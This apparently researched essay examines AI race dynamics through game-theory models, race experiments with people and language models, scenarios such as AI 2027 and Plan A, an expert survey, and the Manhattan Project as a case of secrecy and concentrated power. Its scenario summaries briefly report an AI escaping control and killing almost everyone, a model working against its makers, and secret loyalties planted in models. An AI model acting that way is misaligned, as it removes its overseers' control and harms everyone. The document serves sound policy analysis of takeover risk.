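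| Enmity | One team | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 28% | 23% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 35% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 53% | 58% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% | 78% | 84% |

The best number of teams is three at *e* = 0.2, two at *e* = 0.5, and one at *e* = 1. At *e* = 0.2, the advantage of three teams over two is only about one percentage point, which is not meaningful given where the inputs came from. Doubling μ has the same effect as halving *e*, because the risk depends only on their ratio.

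The result depends just as much on the invented capture chances. If good oversight could lower the single team's chance of capture from 60% to 30%, one team would be the best choice at *e* = 0.2. One team would also be best if the additional teams all took orders from the same government and so did nothing to prevent capture. With a 60% chance of capture whatever the number of teams, having two would raise the total risk to about 67%, because the second team would create a race without making capture less likely. But a background risk of accidents that was the same for any number of teams would raise every total without changing their order.

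The model cannot determine how many projects there should be. Arguing for a particular number requires estimating how much developers fear losing to each other and how quickly the risk that one group seizes control falls as the number of projects grows. The two are connected because developers have more reason to fear losing to a rival who might seize control. Limits on what a winner can do would reduce both the fear of losing and the risk of a takeover.

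Bova and colleagues study one such limit, a "windfall clause" under which developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. This reduces the gap between winning and losing. If every firm pledged half, and valued the donated half as highly as it would value winning, effective enmity would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the two-team risk of disaster from 19% to about 10%. However, they acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. The promise would be hardest to enforce against a firm able to take over a country.

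### What rivals know about one another

One of the stranger results in *Racing to the Precipice* is that knowing more can make everyone less safe. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, with races in which each team knows only its own capability and races in which everything is public. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

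| What teams know | μ = 1, *e* = 0.2 | μ = 2, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 44% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 19% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because no team can tell whether it is weak enough to need to take risks or close enough to a rival for risks to help it win. This is also the least realistic case. Comparing private and public knowledge is more useful, and either can be safer.

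When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks because it would probably lose otherwise, while a strong team can be careful. The winner is therefore reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both teams are excellent. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close. Secrecy between rivals is therefore safer when skill matters a lot and enmity is high, but openness cuts the risk by more than half in the mild rivalry of the table's first column.

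Secrecy also changes the effect of adding competitors. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10% to 22% if capabilities are public. If they are private, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. This reversal requires a high μ, and at μ = 1 adding teams raises the risk in both cases. More competitors therefore do not always mean more danger in this model, although people usually cite it for the claim that they do.

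The original model has no luck in it, and the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, remove that assumption for a race between two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that the first state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

Here *m* is "decisiveness", or how reliably the higher score wins. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if *m* = 1, and more than 99% of the time if *m* = 50. When *m* is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so states prefer to be safe.

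When the model includes luck, public information is riskier than private information only if decisiveness (*m*) is high. In the plotted example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at about *m* = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. Below that, public information is safer because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard, which outweighs the danger that others discover they are close.

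Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness with improvements to existing technology. If AGI mostly requires more computing power and refinements of current methods, decisiveness may be high, and it may increase as AGI gets nearer. Revealing capabilities would then be more dangerous late in the race than early on.

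Four historical cases illustrate the theory. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was closer than it had thought and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. This fits the prediction that rivals race harder when they know they are close. In the missile race of the same period, unproven Soviet boasts convinced the US Air Force that it was far behind, and the Americans built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 they had discovered that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40.

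The missile case fits the theory less well than it first appears. In the model, a state that finds it has a large lead should relax, but the United States had over 1,000 of these missiles by 1965 and built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. The other two cases are South Africa's secret nuclear programme and the many countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because there is only one for each combination of public or private knowledge and a small or large gap.

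These results concern only what rivals know, but a developer that hides its progress from rivals usually also hides it from the public and most of its own staff. Secrecy may therefore reduce racing while making it easier for one group to seize control.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects might compare. In the table's second column, secrecy reduces the two-team risk of disaster from 42% to 33%. If the chance of capture after a safe win is 20% in an open race, secrecy lowers the total risk only if that chance stays below 30%. This margin is small, especially since secrecy helps only when enmity is high, and high enmity is a sign that the rivals fear what the winner will do. A developer could escape the dilemma by showing its capabilities to inspectors but not to rivals. However, inspectors can leak information, and this trade-off between transparency and security has often been a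 problem in arms control.

In the original model only the winner's precautions count, but in reality the losers also run dangerous experiments during the race. In another extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk too, and the states take less care. Each state bears the whole loss of speed from its own caution, while the benefit depends partly on what its rival does.

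### Speed, safety and the number of firms

In the original model, each team's capability is random. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models how firms divide limited money, chips and staff between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

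They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms speeds up the whole industry and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. A firm with many competitors gains more from speed, because if it slows down, another firm will probably win. Because the pool is fixed, the danger comes from how firms divide their spending, not from new firms bringing in extra money.

Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only below a critical market size. Above it, they race even though the expected value is negative. In an account of the work published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it,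 and why they might sincerely want regulation that binds their competitors too.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on precautions, but they make doom more likely when there are many. Restricting chips could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry and help in a crowded one, so merging the leading companies could make it counterproductive to ration their computing power.

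Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider several policies, each of which helps in some circumstances:

- Mergers reduce the number of firms and so the pressure for speed.
- Limits on computing power or other resources can make a crowded race safer.
- If a firm can make a believable commitment to go slower and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down in response.
- A cautious public project could enter the race and lead private firms to be more careful.

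UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This is good advice if the only danger is the catastrophe in the model, which results from developing or deploying AGI unsafely. A seizure of power by a careful monopolist would not count as such a catastrophe. Similarly, a public project might be the safest entrant in the race, but it would also give a government its own AGI. Whether that makes a seizure of power more likely depends on who controls the project.

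Domestic mergers might also increase a country's lead over a foreign rival. In the original model, a bigger lead can only improve safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a more complicated answer. If the rivalry is moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of this work, report that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A desperate state may prefer a dangerous shortcut to certain defeat. An American merger that left China far behind could therefore make China less careful, even if it gave the merged project plenty of time for safety work.

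### Whether states could trust each other to stop

Katzke and Futerman think a race between states is a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to hold back if its rival does, and races only because it expects the rival to race. People often assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman suggest these payoffs for one state in the trust dilemma.

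| One's own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If both states hold back, or both race, neither gains by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back has an expected value of 10*q* and racing has one of 1 + *q*, so with these numbers the state should hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine.

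The result depends on how bad racing would be even for a state that races alone. Katzke and Futerman describe three dangers (war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home), any one of which could make winning worse than nobody building superintelligence. They address this argument to people who already believe that AI would give the winner a decisive advantage. It is weaker for someone who expects a large but ordinary advantage, because winning would then be less dangerous too.

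They add that their analysis holds even if states prefer mutual restraint only slightly. Mutual restraint would indeed still be stable once both states had chosen it, but it would be much harder to reach. If its payoff were 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would show restraint before choosing restraint itself. At a payoff of 2.2, it would need to be about 83% confident. Inspections would then have to provide much more of that confidence.

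One of their examples also shows how easily fear of a rival can lead a country to abandon caution. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, risking human extinction. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination just as bad as losing control. It will then go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement with China would change that decision only if it reduced the 20% to below 10%.

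Katzke and Futerman rightly count the loss of democracy as a cost to the state, but if a faction seizes control, that loss may benefit the officials who would then be in charge. If the people deciding whether to race value winning alone at 12, because they expect to run the country, racing is the better choice for them whatever the rival does. The trust dilemma then turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, although the payoffs for the country as a whole have not changed.

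### Pre-emption and the case for a moratorium

Recent models differ on whether a bigger potential disaster would make anyone stop. The older model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) suggests that it can. Developers in that model imitate whoever is doing well. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize is close, everyone would be better off being safe once *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but developers keep copying the unsafe ones until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and regulation would help when *p* is between them.

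This result depends on the length of the race. If the prize is a long way off, income earned during the race matters more than finishing first, and safe developers usually do better even without regulation. Researchers have since had people play versions of this game in laboratory experiments.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the disaster doesn't deter anyone. In this model two players decide when to deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and *D* the damage to each player if it is not. The player that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

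leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But leading has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which can be far higher. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss.

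For example, let *I* = 1, *D* = 20, *S* = 0 and π = 0.8. A player will deploy once AGI is worth more than 1.25, although deploying has a positive expected value only above 6.25. Doubling the damage to 40 raises the second threshold to 11.25 but leaves the first at 1.25. The incentive to deploy is even stronger if each player thinks the other is more careless. A player who puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 75% would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, to keep the rival from going first.

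The result depends on comparing leading with following. Tan includes no payoff for neither player deploying, because he assumes the race is under way and the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting gave even a fair chance that neither would deploy, the damage would no longer cancel out of the comparison. Tan accepts that the situation is different before a race begins, and contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable.

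Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, and sharing the prize. In the example above, the suicide region disappears only if the follower gets at least 44% of the value. That is a large share for a winner to give up, and as with the windfall clause, a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause out of self-interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and that a state which pauses and still wins avoids the risk entirely. They measure the cost of catastrophe, *C*, against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

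- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, a state will pause whatever its rival does.

Pausing is easier when there is more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. In an unequal contest, the leading state may have enough of an advantage to pause safely, while the state behind may race because it sees racing as its only chance.

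The damage matters in this model because the states can remove the risk if both pause, whereas Tan's players face the same risk whether they lead or follow. A politician choosing between the models should therefore ask whether restraint would change what the rival does. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues pointed to surveys, open letters and new government institutes as signs that people were taking the risk more seriously, which would raise *C* as governments perceive it. These signs are weak evidence of how much governments would give up to avoid a catastrophe, since founding an institute requires a far smaller sacrifice than stopping a programme.

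Their "moratorium" is also milder than it sounds, because one state still wins after both have paused, and it still gets the full winner's advantage. A pause removes the risk of losing control, but the winner could still dominate everyone else. The model also treats each state as a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians within a state play strategic games of their own, and give the example of a ruling party that wants to stay in office. Such a party might well continue a race that no longer served the country's interest, particularly if winning would let it stay in power without facing another election.

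## Race experiments, scenarios and expert surveys

The models above assume that players reliably move towards whatever benefits them most. The Anh Han, who helped to build the imitation model in *To regulate or not*, has since tested how people behave in a similar race.

### People racing in pairs

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to run companies racing against each other. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They also immediately earned 2 or 2.4 points for an unsafe move and 0.6 or 1 for a safe one, depending on what the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth and after each later one. The company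 in front at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

A company that won the race could lose all its points if it had played unsafe. The researchers gave each pair a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and the winner's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe. With a 60% maximum, a company that won after playing unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing its points. A company that finished behind kept its points however often it had played unsafe.

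The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but unsafe play was almost identical in the two groups. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. A 10% group that they added later did differ from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Unsafe play was higher at the higher risks according to a figure caption, but lower according to the discussion.

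Even a 90% maximum risk of losing everything gives players little reason to be completely safe. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the race outright but has a 10% chance of losing everything, and so earns about 99 points on average.

Fernández Domingos and Han built a mathematical model of this game in which players copy whichever strategies earn most. When copying is strong, the model predicts that unsafe play will fall from 98% of moves at the 60% maximum to 2% at the 90% maximum. Nothing like that drop occurred in the experiment. The model fits the results only with much weaker copying and more random behaviour, which is a reason not to take the sharp thresholds in such models literally.

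The positive findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. They come from 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern is that players tended to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. For players who had just played safe and were roughly level with their rival, the regression coefficient is 0.607 (standard error 0.192), which raises an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65% (95% confidence interval 56% to 73%).

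The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third (coefficient on lead −0.296, standard error 0.149, *p* = 0.048). Leaving players' first moves out of the regression shrinks the coefficient to −0.238, which is no longer statistically significant. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate changes sign, so those in front were slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

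The researchers' preregistered regression accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, both effects just miss the usual threshold for significance (*p* ≈ 0.06), and the effect of a rival's unsafe move is less than half as large. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

The idea that people copy a rival's recklessness is plausible, and the experiment gives it some support. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that rivalry made people less careful than they would have been alone.

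### AI models playing the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up published in August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the game to AI language models and added races with three, four and five players. They first tested whether a model could follow the game by asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. Once the race was moving, its accuracy fell to 22% for updating the state of play and 17% for calculating expected payoffs.

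Wording also changed what the model did. In one test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through different stories. Six of the stories changed the model's moves when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The comparison wasn't perfectly balanced, but the choice of letter should not have affected a player who understood the game.

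The two-player results come from seven other models, including GPT-5-nano, Claude Opus 5 and several of Google's Gemini models. Larger models may well follow the race better than Qwen does, but Pham and colleagues did not give them the same test. The seven models behaved very differently. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, while people averaged 56%. Instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Telling a model to play as a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If that carried over to real work, a chief executive who replaced cautious staff with AI could make it act recklessly just by instructing it to take risks.

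Only two models, both small ones from OpenAI, played in the larger races that Pham and colleagues analysed:

| Share of moves that were unsafe | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model played steadily less safely as the number of players increased. Even a steady decline in safe play would have been hard to interpret, because adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone plays safe, each company earns a third of a point per round in a three-player race but loses a fifth of a point in a five-player one. Prompt length also changed, and there were no matching two-player races. The prediction that more competitors means more danger, which several of the mathematical models make under some conditions, therefore remains untested.

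The effect of position in the race was just as hard to interpret. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, much as the falling-behind theory predicts. Under the most risk-loving instructions, it played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues think this may be because unsafe moves are faster, so the most reckless players tend to end up in front. The same problem affects the human experiment, where players' positions also depended on their own earlier choices. Starting some players ahead at random would help separate the effect of position on risk-taking from the effect of risk-taking on position.

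### What scenarios and war games can show

A written scenario can include governments, armies and hidden research programmes, unlike a game with two buttons. The writer has to say who does what at each stage, which can expose gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. War games add players who don't know how the story ends and may try something the designers never considered.

Neither method can show how likely an outcome is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a policy researcher, complaining that scenarios lock readers into the writer's assumptions and that it is easy to write one that favours a particular outcome. Writing several scenarios helps somewhat. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five that differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Readers can compare them to see what changes when one project pulls ahead, but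 the same writers still decide what happens in each.

War games have the advantage that the designers don't control the players' choices. A 2025 study in *Futures* by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The recurring themes include destabilising races, strained agreements and the importance of cybersecurity. Facilitators' impressions can reveal such patterns, but they are a poor way to measure whether players who hid their progress or merged their projects were more likely to seize control. Organisers could investigate that by logging every secret move and merger, and by running the same game with and without secrecy.

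### From AI 2027 to Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose team includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on war games, trends and expert feedback to write *AI 2027*. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, a leading American company called OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, so the public has little idea how quickly they are improving. China steals one of the models and gathers its researchers in a central project. After a leak reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers, a small committee of executives and officials decides what to do.

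The story then has two endings. If the committee keeps racing, the AI escapes control and eventually kills almost everyone. If it slows down, the government moves most of the other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, and the committee ends up directing a superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to its successor, describes the likely outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction". The slower ending provides the extra time for safety that supporters of a merger want, but it also concentrates power as opponents fear.

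The AI Futures Project published the successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario starts with a similar race that would have produced superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Each country inspects the other's data centres. Companies keep building AI, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together.

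*Plan A* would remove most of the secrecy around frontier AI development. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the data centres that train frontier models would publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects this openness to speed up safety research and expose hidden biases. It would also make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model, since rival engineers could see the work.

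Oversight would no longer depend on one small committee. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch the work inside each guarded data centre and report anything suspicious to people. Several companies in several countries would also have models of similar ability, which comes closer to real plurality than either ending of *AI 2027*. The main exception is the limit itself, which the United States and China would control. Other governments would get access and a share of the wealth but little say.

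Equal access to models might still leave countries very unequal. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. *Plan A* therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all the participating countries can monitor. It also takes cheating into account. *Plan A* estimates that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

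Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AI systems are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over the use of force. Elected politicians and party leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This would restore a check that Forethought fears losing when machines replace soldiers, who can refuse orders. It also depends on working out how a machine should decide which orders are illegal. If a faction had corrupted the systems before the handover, it would gain the final say over the use of force.

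Critics have mostly objected to the scenario's politics. By design, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries act in ways the writers consider realistic. That is a reasonable way to work out what a good policy would look like, but it leaves out one of the main dangers, because a president who wanted to use the national AI programme to stay in power would either refuse to sign the deal or sign it and then evade it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes wider public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the agreement has no decision procedures. Without them, it isn't clear what would happen if China wanted to raise the limit and the United States did not.

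A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises another possibility that the plan leaves out. A government that believed superintelligence was near might take over the AI companies, and American law already gives the US government some of the powers it would need. The reader doubts that private ownership could survive alongside a deal with China. If the reader is right, the crisis that made the deal possible could also eliminate the many independent companies that are *Plan A*'s most important safeguard against capture.

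### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated how severe the harm from 24 risks would be over five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Power centralisation averaged 3.47, almost level with the three highest risks at 3.49.

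The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18% (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 11% with practical, cost-effective precautions. They each chose their three biggest concerns, and 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

They were more hopeful about racing, where their estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from competition between developers or states fell from about 17% to 7% with precautions. This suggests they think restraining a race is easier than keeping power spread out. But they rated each risk separately, so it is unclear whether they expected a slower race to also reduce the concentration of power.

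The 18% covers outcomes other than a group seizing control, so it is not a forecast of capture. The study defined power centralisation broadly, without mentioning seizure of control, reversibility or secrecy. Its threshold for catastrophe was just as broad, covering more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or political damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Two experts could both have answered 18% with one imagining a monopoly that caused huge financial losses and the other a permanent dictatorship.

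The number may also be too high as a probability. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Power centralisation was among the risks the experts disagreed on most, because there is no obvious historical rate to start from. For most of the 24 risks, they gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. For a seizure of control, that means relying on some of the institutions whose leaders are best placed to carry it out.

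### What a test of capture would need

None of these experiments tested capture itself. A player could take nothing from a rival except the prize, and the game ended when somebody won, so nobody had to live under the winner's control. Players therefore had no reason to take extra risks out of fear of being dominated, which is the fear that enmity represents in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Players also saw each other's moves and progress, which ruled out secrecy between rivals. One person or one AI model made all of a company's decisions, so there were no colleagues to deceive.

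Researchers could fairly easily design race experiments in which the winner of one race sets the payoffs for the next, and the losers can overturn that decision only if enough of them act together. Some companies could hide their progress, and each company could have a boss and several employees who are free to refuse instructions or warn outsiders. Researchers could then vary the number of companies and the amount of secrecy to see when players seize control and when others stop them. But volunteers playing for points would still reveal little about what officials or soldiers do when they could be imprisoned or killed for disobeying.

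## The atomic bomb as a historical case

In the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, people with real power made the kinds of choices that players in a race experiment can only imitate. The American government started the project because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, hid it from almost all of Congress, and was the only government with atomic weapons when the war ended. These facts fit the argument against concentrated development, but the United States did not go on to take control of the world, and no faction seized power within the country.

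### From a German threat to a secret command

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, briefed President Franklin Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on the prospects for a bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. German scientists had been the first to achieve fission, in 1938. Henry Stimson, then Secretary of War, later wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that American officials hurried because in 1941 and 1942 they thought Germany was ahead.

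Very few people discussed what to do with an atomic bomb. Bush listed five in a March 1942 letter to Roosevelt: Wallace, Stimson, General George Marshall, the chemist James Conant and himself. Later that year General Leslie Groves took command of the project and divided it into compartments. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

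Control over information gave Groves a lot of power. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how his job grew from building factories to directing research, weapon design and intelligence, and finally to helping plan the bombing missions. He won arguments by pointing out that his opponents hadn't seen the secret evidence, and he called several critics careless with secrets or even disloyal. He never tried to seize the government, but he had many of the advantages that a faction trying to do so would want.

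### What Congress and Truman knew

At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 that was no longer enough, and officials asked congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says only seven or eight members of Congress knew. One senator got a phone call an hour before the secret meeting and was told not to let his staff know where he was going. Edmondson found no record of anyone questioning the item in the floor debates.

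The project was too big to hide completely. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, reported in February 1945 that it employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. His *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) describes a closed hearing at which he gave a House subcommittee the cost, refused to answer several other questions and met no opposition. But Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who investigated military waste, threatened to demand an inquiry. Patterson proposed to show him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he expected to satisfy Engel for a while. He also suggested letting a few trusted members of Congress visit the main sites.

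Engel saw the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but only after Roosevelt's death. One stubborn legislator could gain some access to the project, but it was too late and too limited to affect how the government would use the bomb. Congress could legally have cut off the money at any time, but it lacked the information to decide whether to do so.

As a senator, Harry Truman had also tried to investigate. He led a committee on wartime waste that planned to visit the plutonium site in Washington State, but the War Department refused. He became vice president in January 1945 but, unlike Wallace, did not join the small group that discussed atomic policy. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein dates Truman's first full briefing to 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. In no more than 45 minutes, Groves presented a 23-page report and Stimson a three-page memo. Wellerstein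 thinks Truman still misunderstood the plans in late July, when he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Truman had the authority to decide, but he depended on the men who had prepared the plan to explain it to him.

Secrecy worked much less well against the Soviet Union. Soviet spies were gathering information about the project by 1943, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on it, passed them details. Stalin's government therefore knew important things about the American bomb that most members of Congress did not. This seriously weakens the argument for keeping a project secret at home in order to keep it secret abroad.

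### Why work continued after the German threat faded

British scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists says the British made no great effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they were told.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, thought the Allies needed a bomb only to deter a German one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left late that year, once it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, no other scientist left for moral reasons. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) adds that security officers accused him of spying and that he was not free to tell his colleagues why he was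 leaving. His departure could therefore do little to make others reconsider.

The official reasons for building the bomb had changed by April 1945. Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should end the war sooner and that the United States would be safer if it kept its lead. Germany surrendered two weeks later, more than two months before the first test. The project still had a purpose, because the war with Japan was still going on. Stimson maintained that shortening the war had been an aim from the beginning, and that he never heard a responsible member of the government suggest not using the bomb. Fear of Germany explains why the project started in such a hurry better than why it continued.

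In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land first. It warned that using the bomb without notice would make an arms race harder to prevent. In July the Chicago physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition passed through three people, ending with Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. While Szilard was still collecting signatures, Groves wrote to a British government adviser for evidence against him, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents.

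Compartmentalization can't fully explain why so few people objected. Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, had insisted on weekly scientific meetings where senior staff could talk freely. Yet no one joined Rotblat when he left Los Alamos, and the best-known protests came from Chicago. Most people who knew what they were building chose to finish it, whether out of patriotism, scientific interest or hope of ending the war. If an AI developer told all its staff about its newest model, most of them might also carry on working.

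### Four years of monopoly

Only the United States had atomic weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and it had surprisingly few. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) gives higher figures than the Department of Energy (1993) figures below, but both show that the stockpile grew slowly at first.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
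| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

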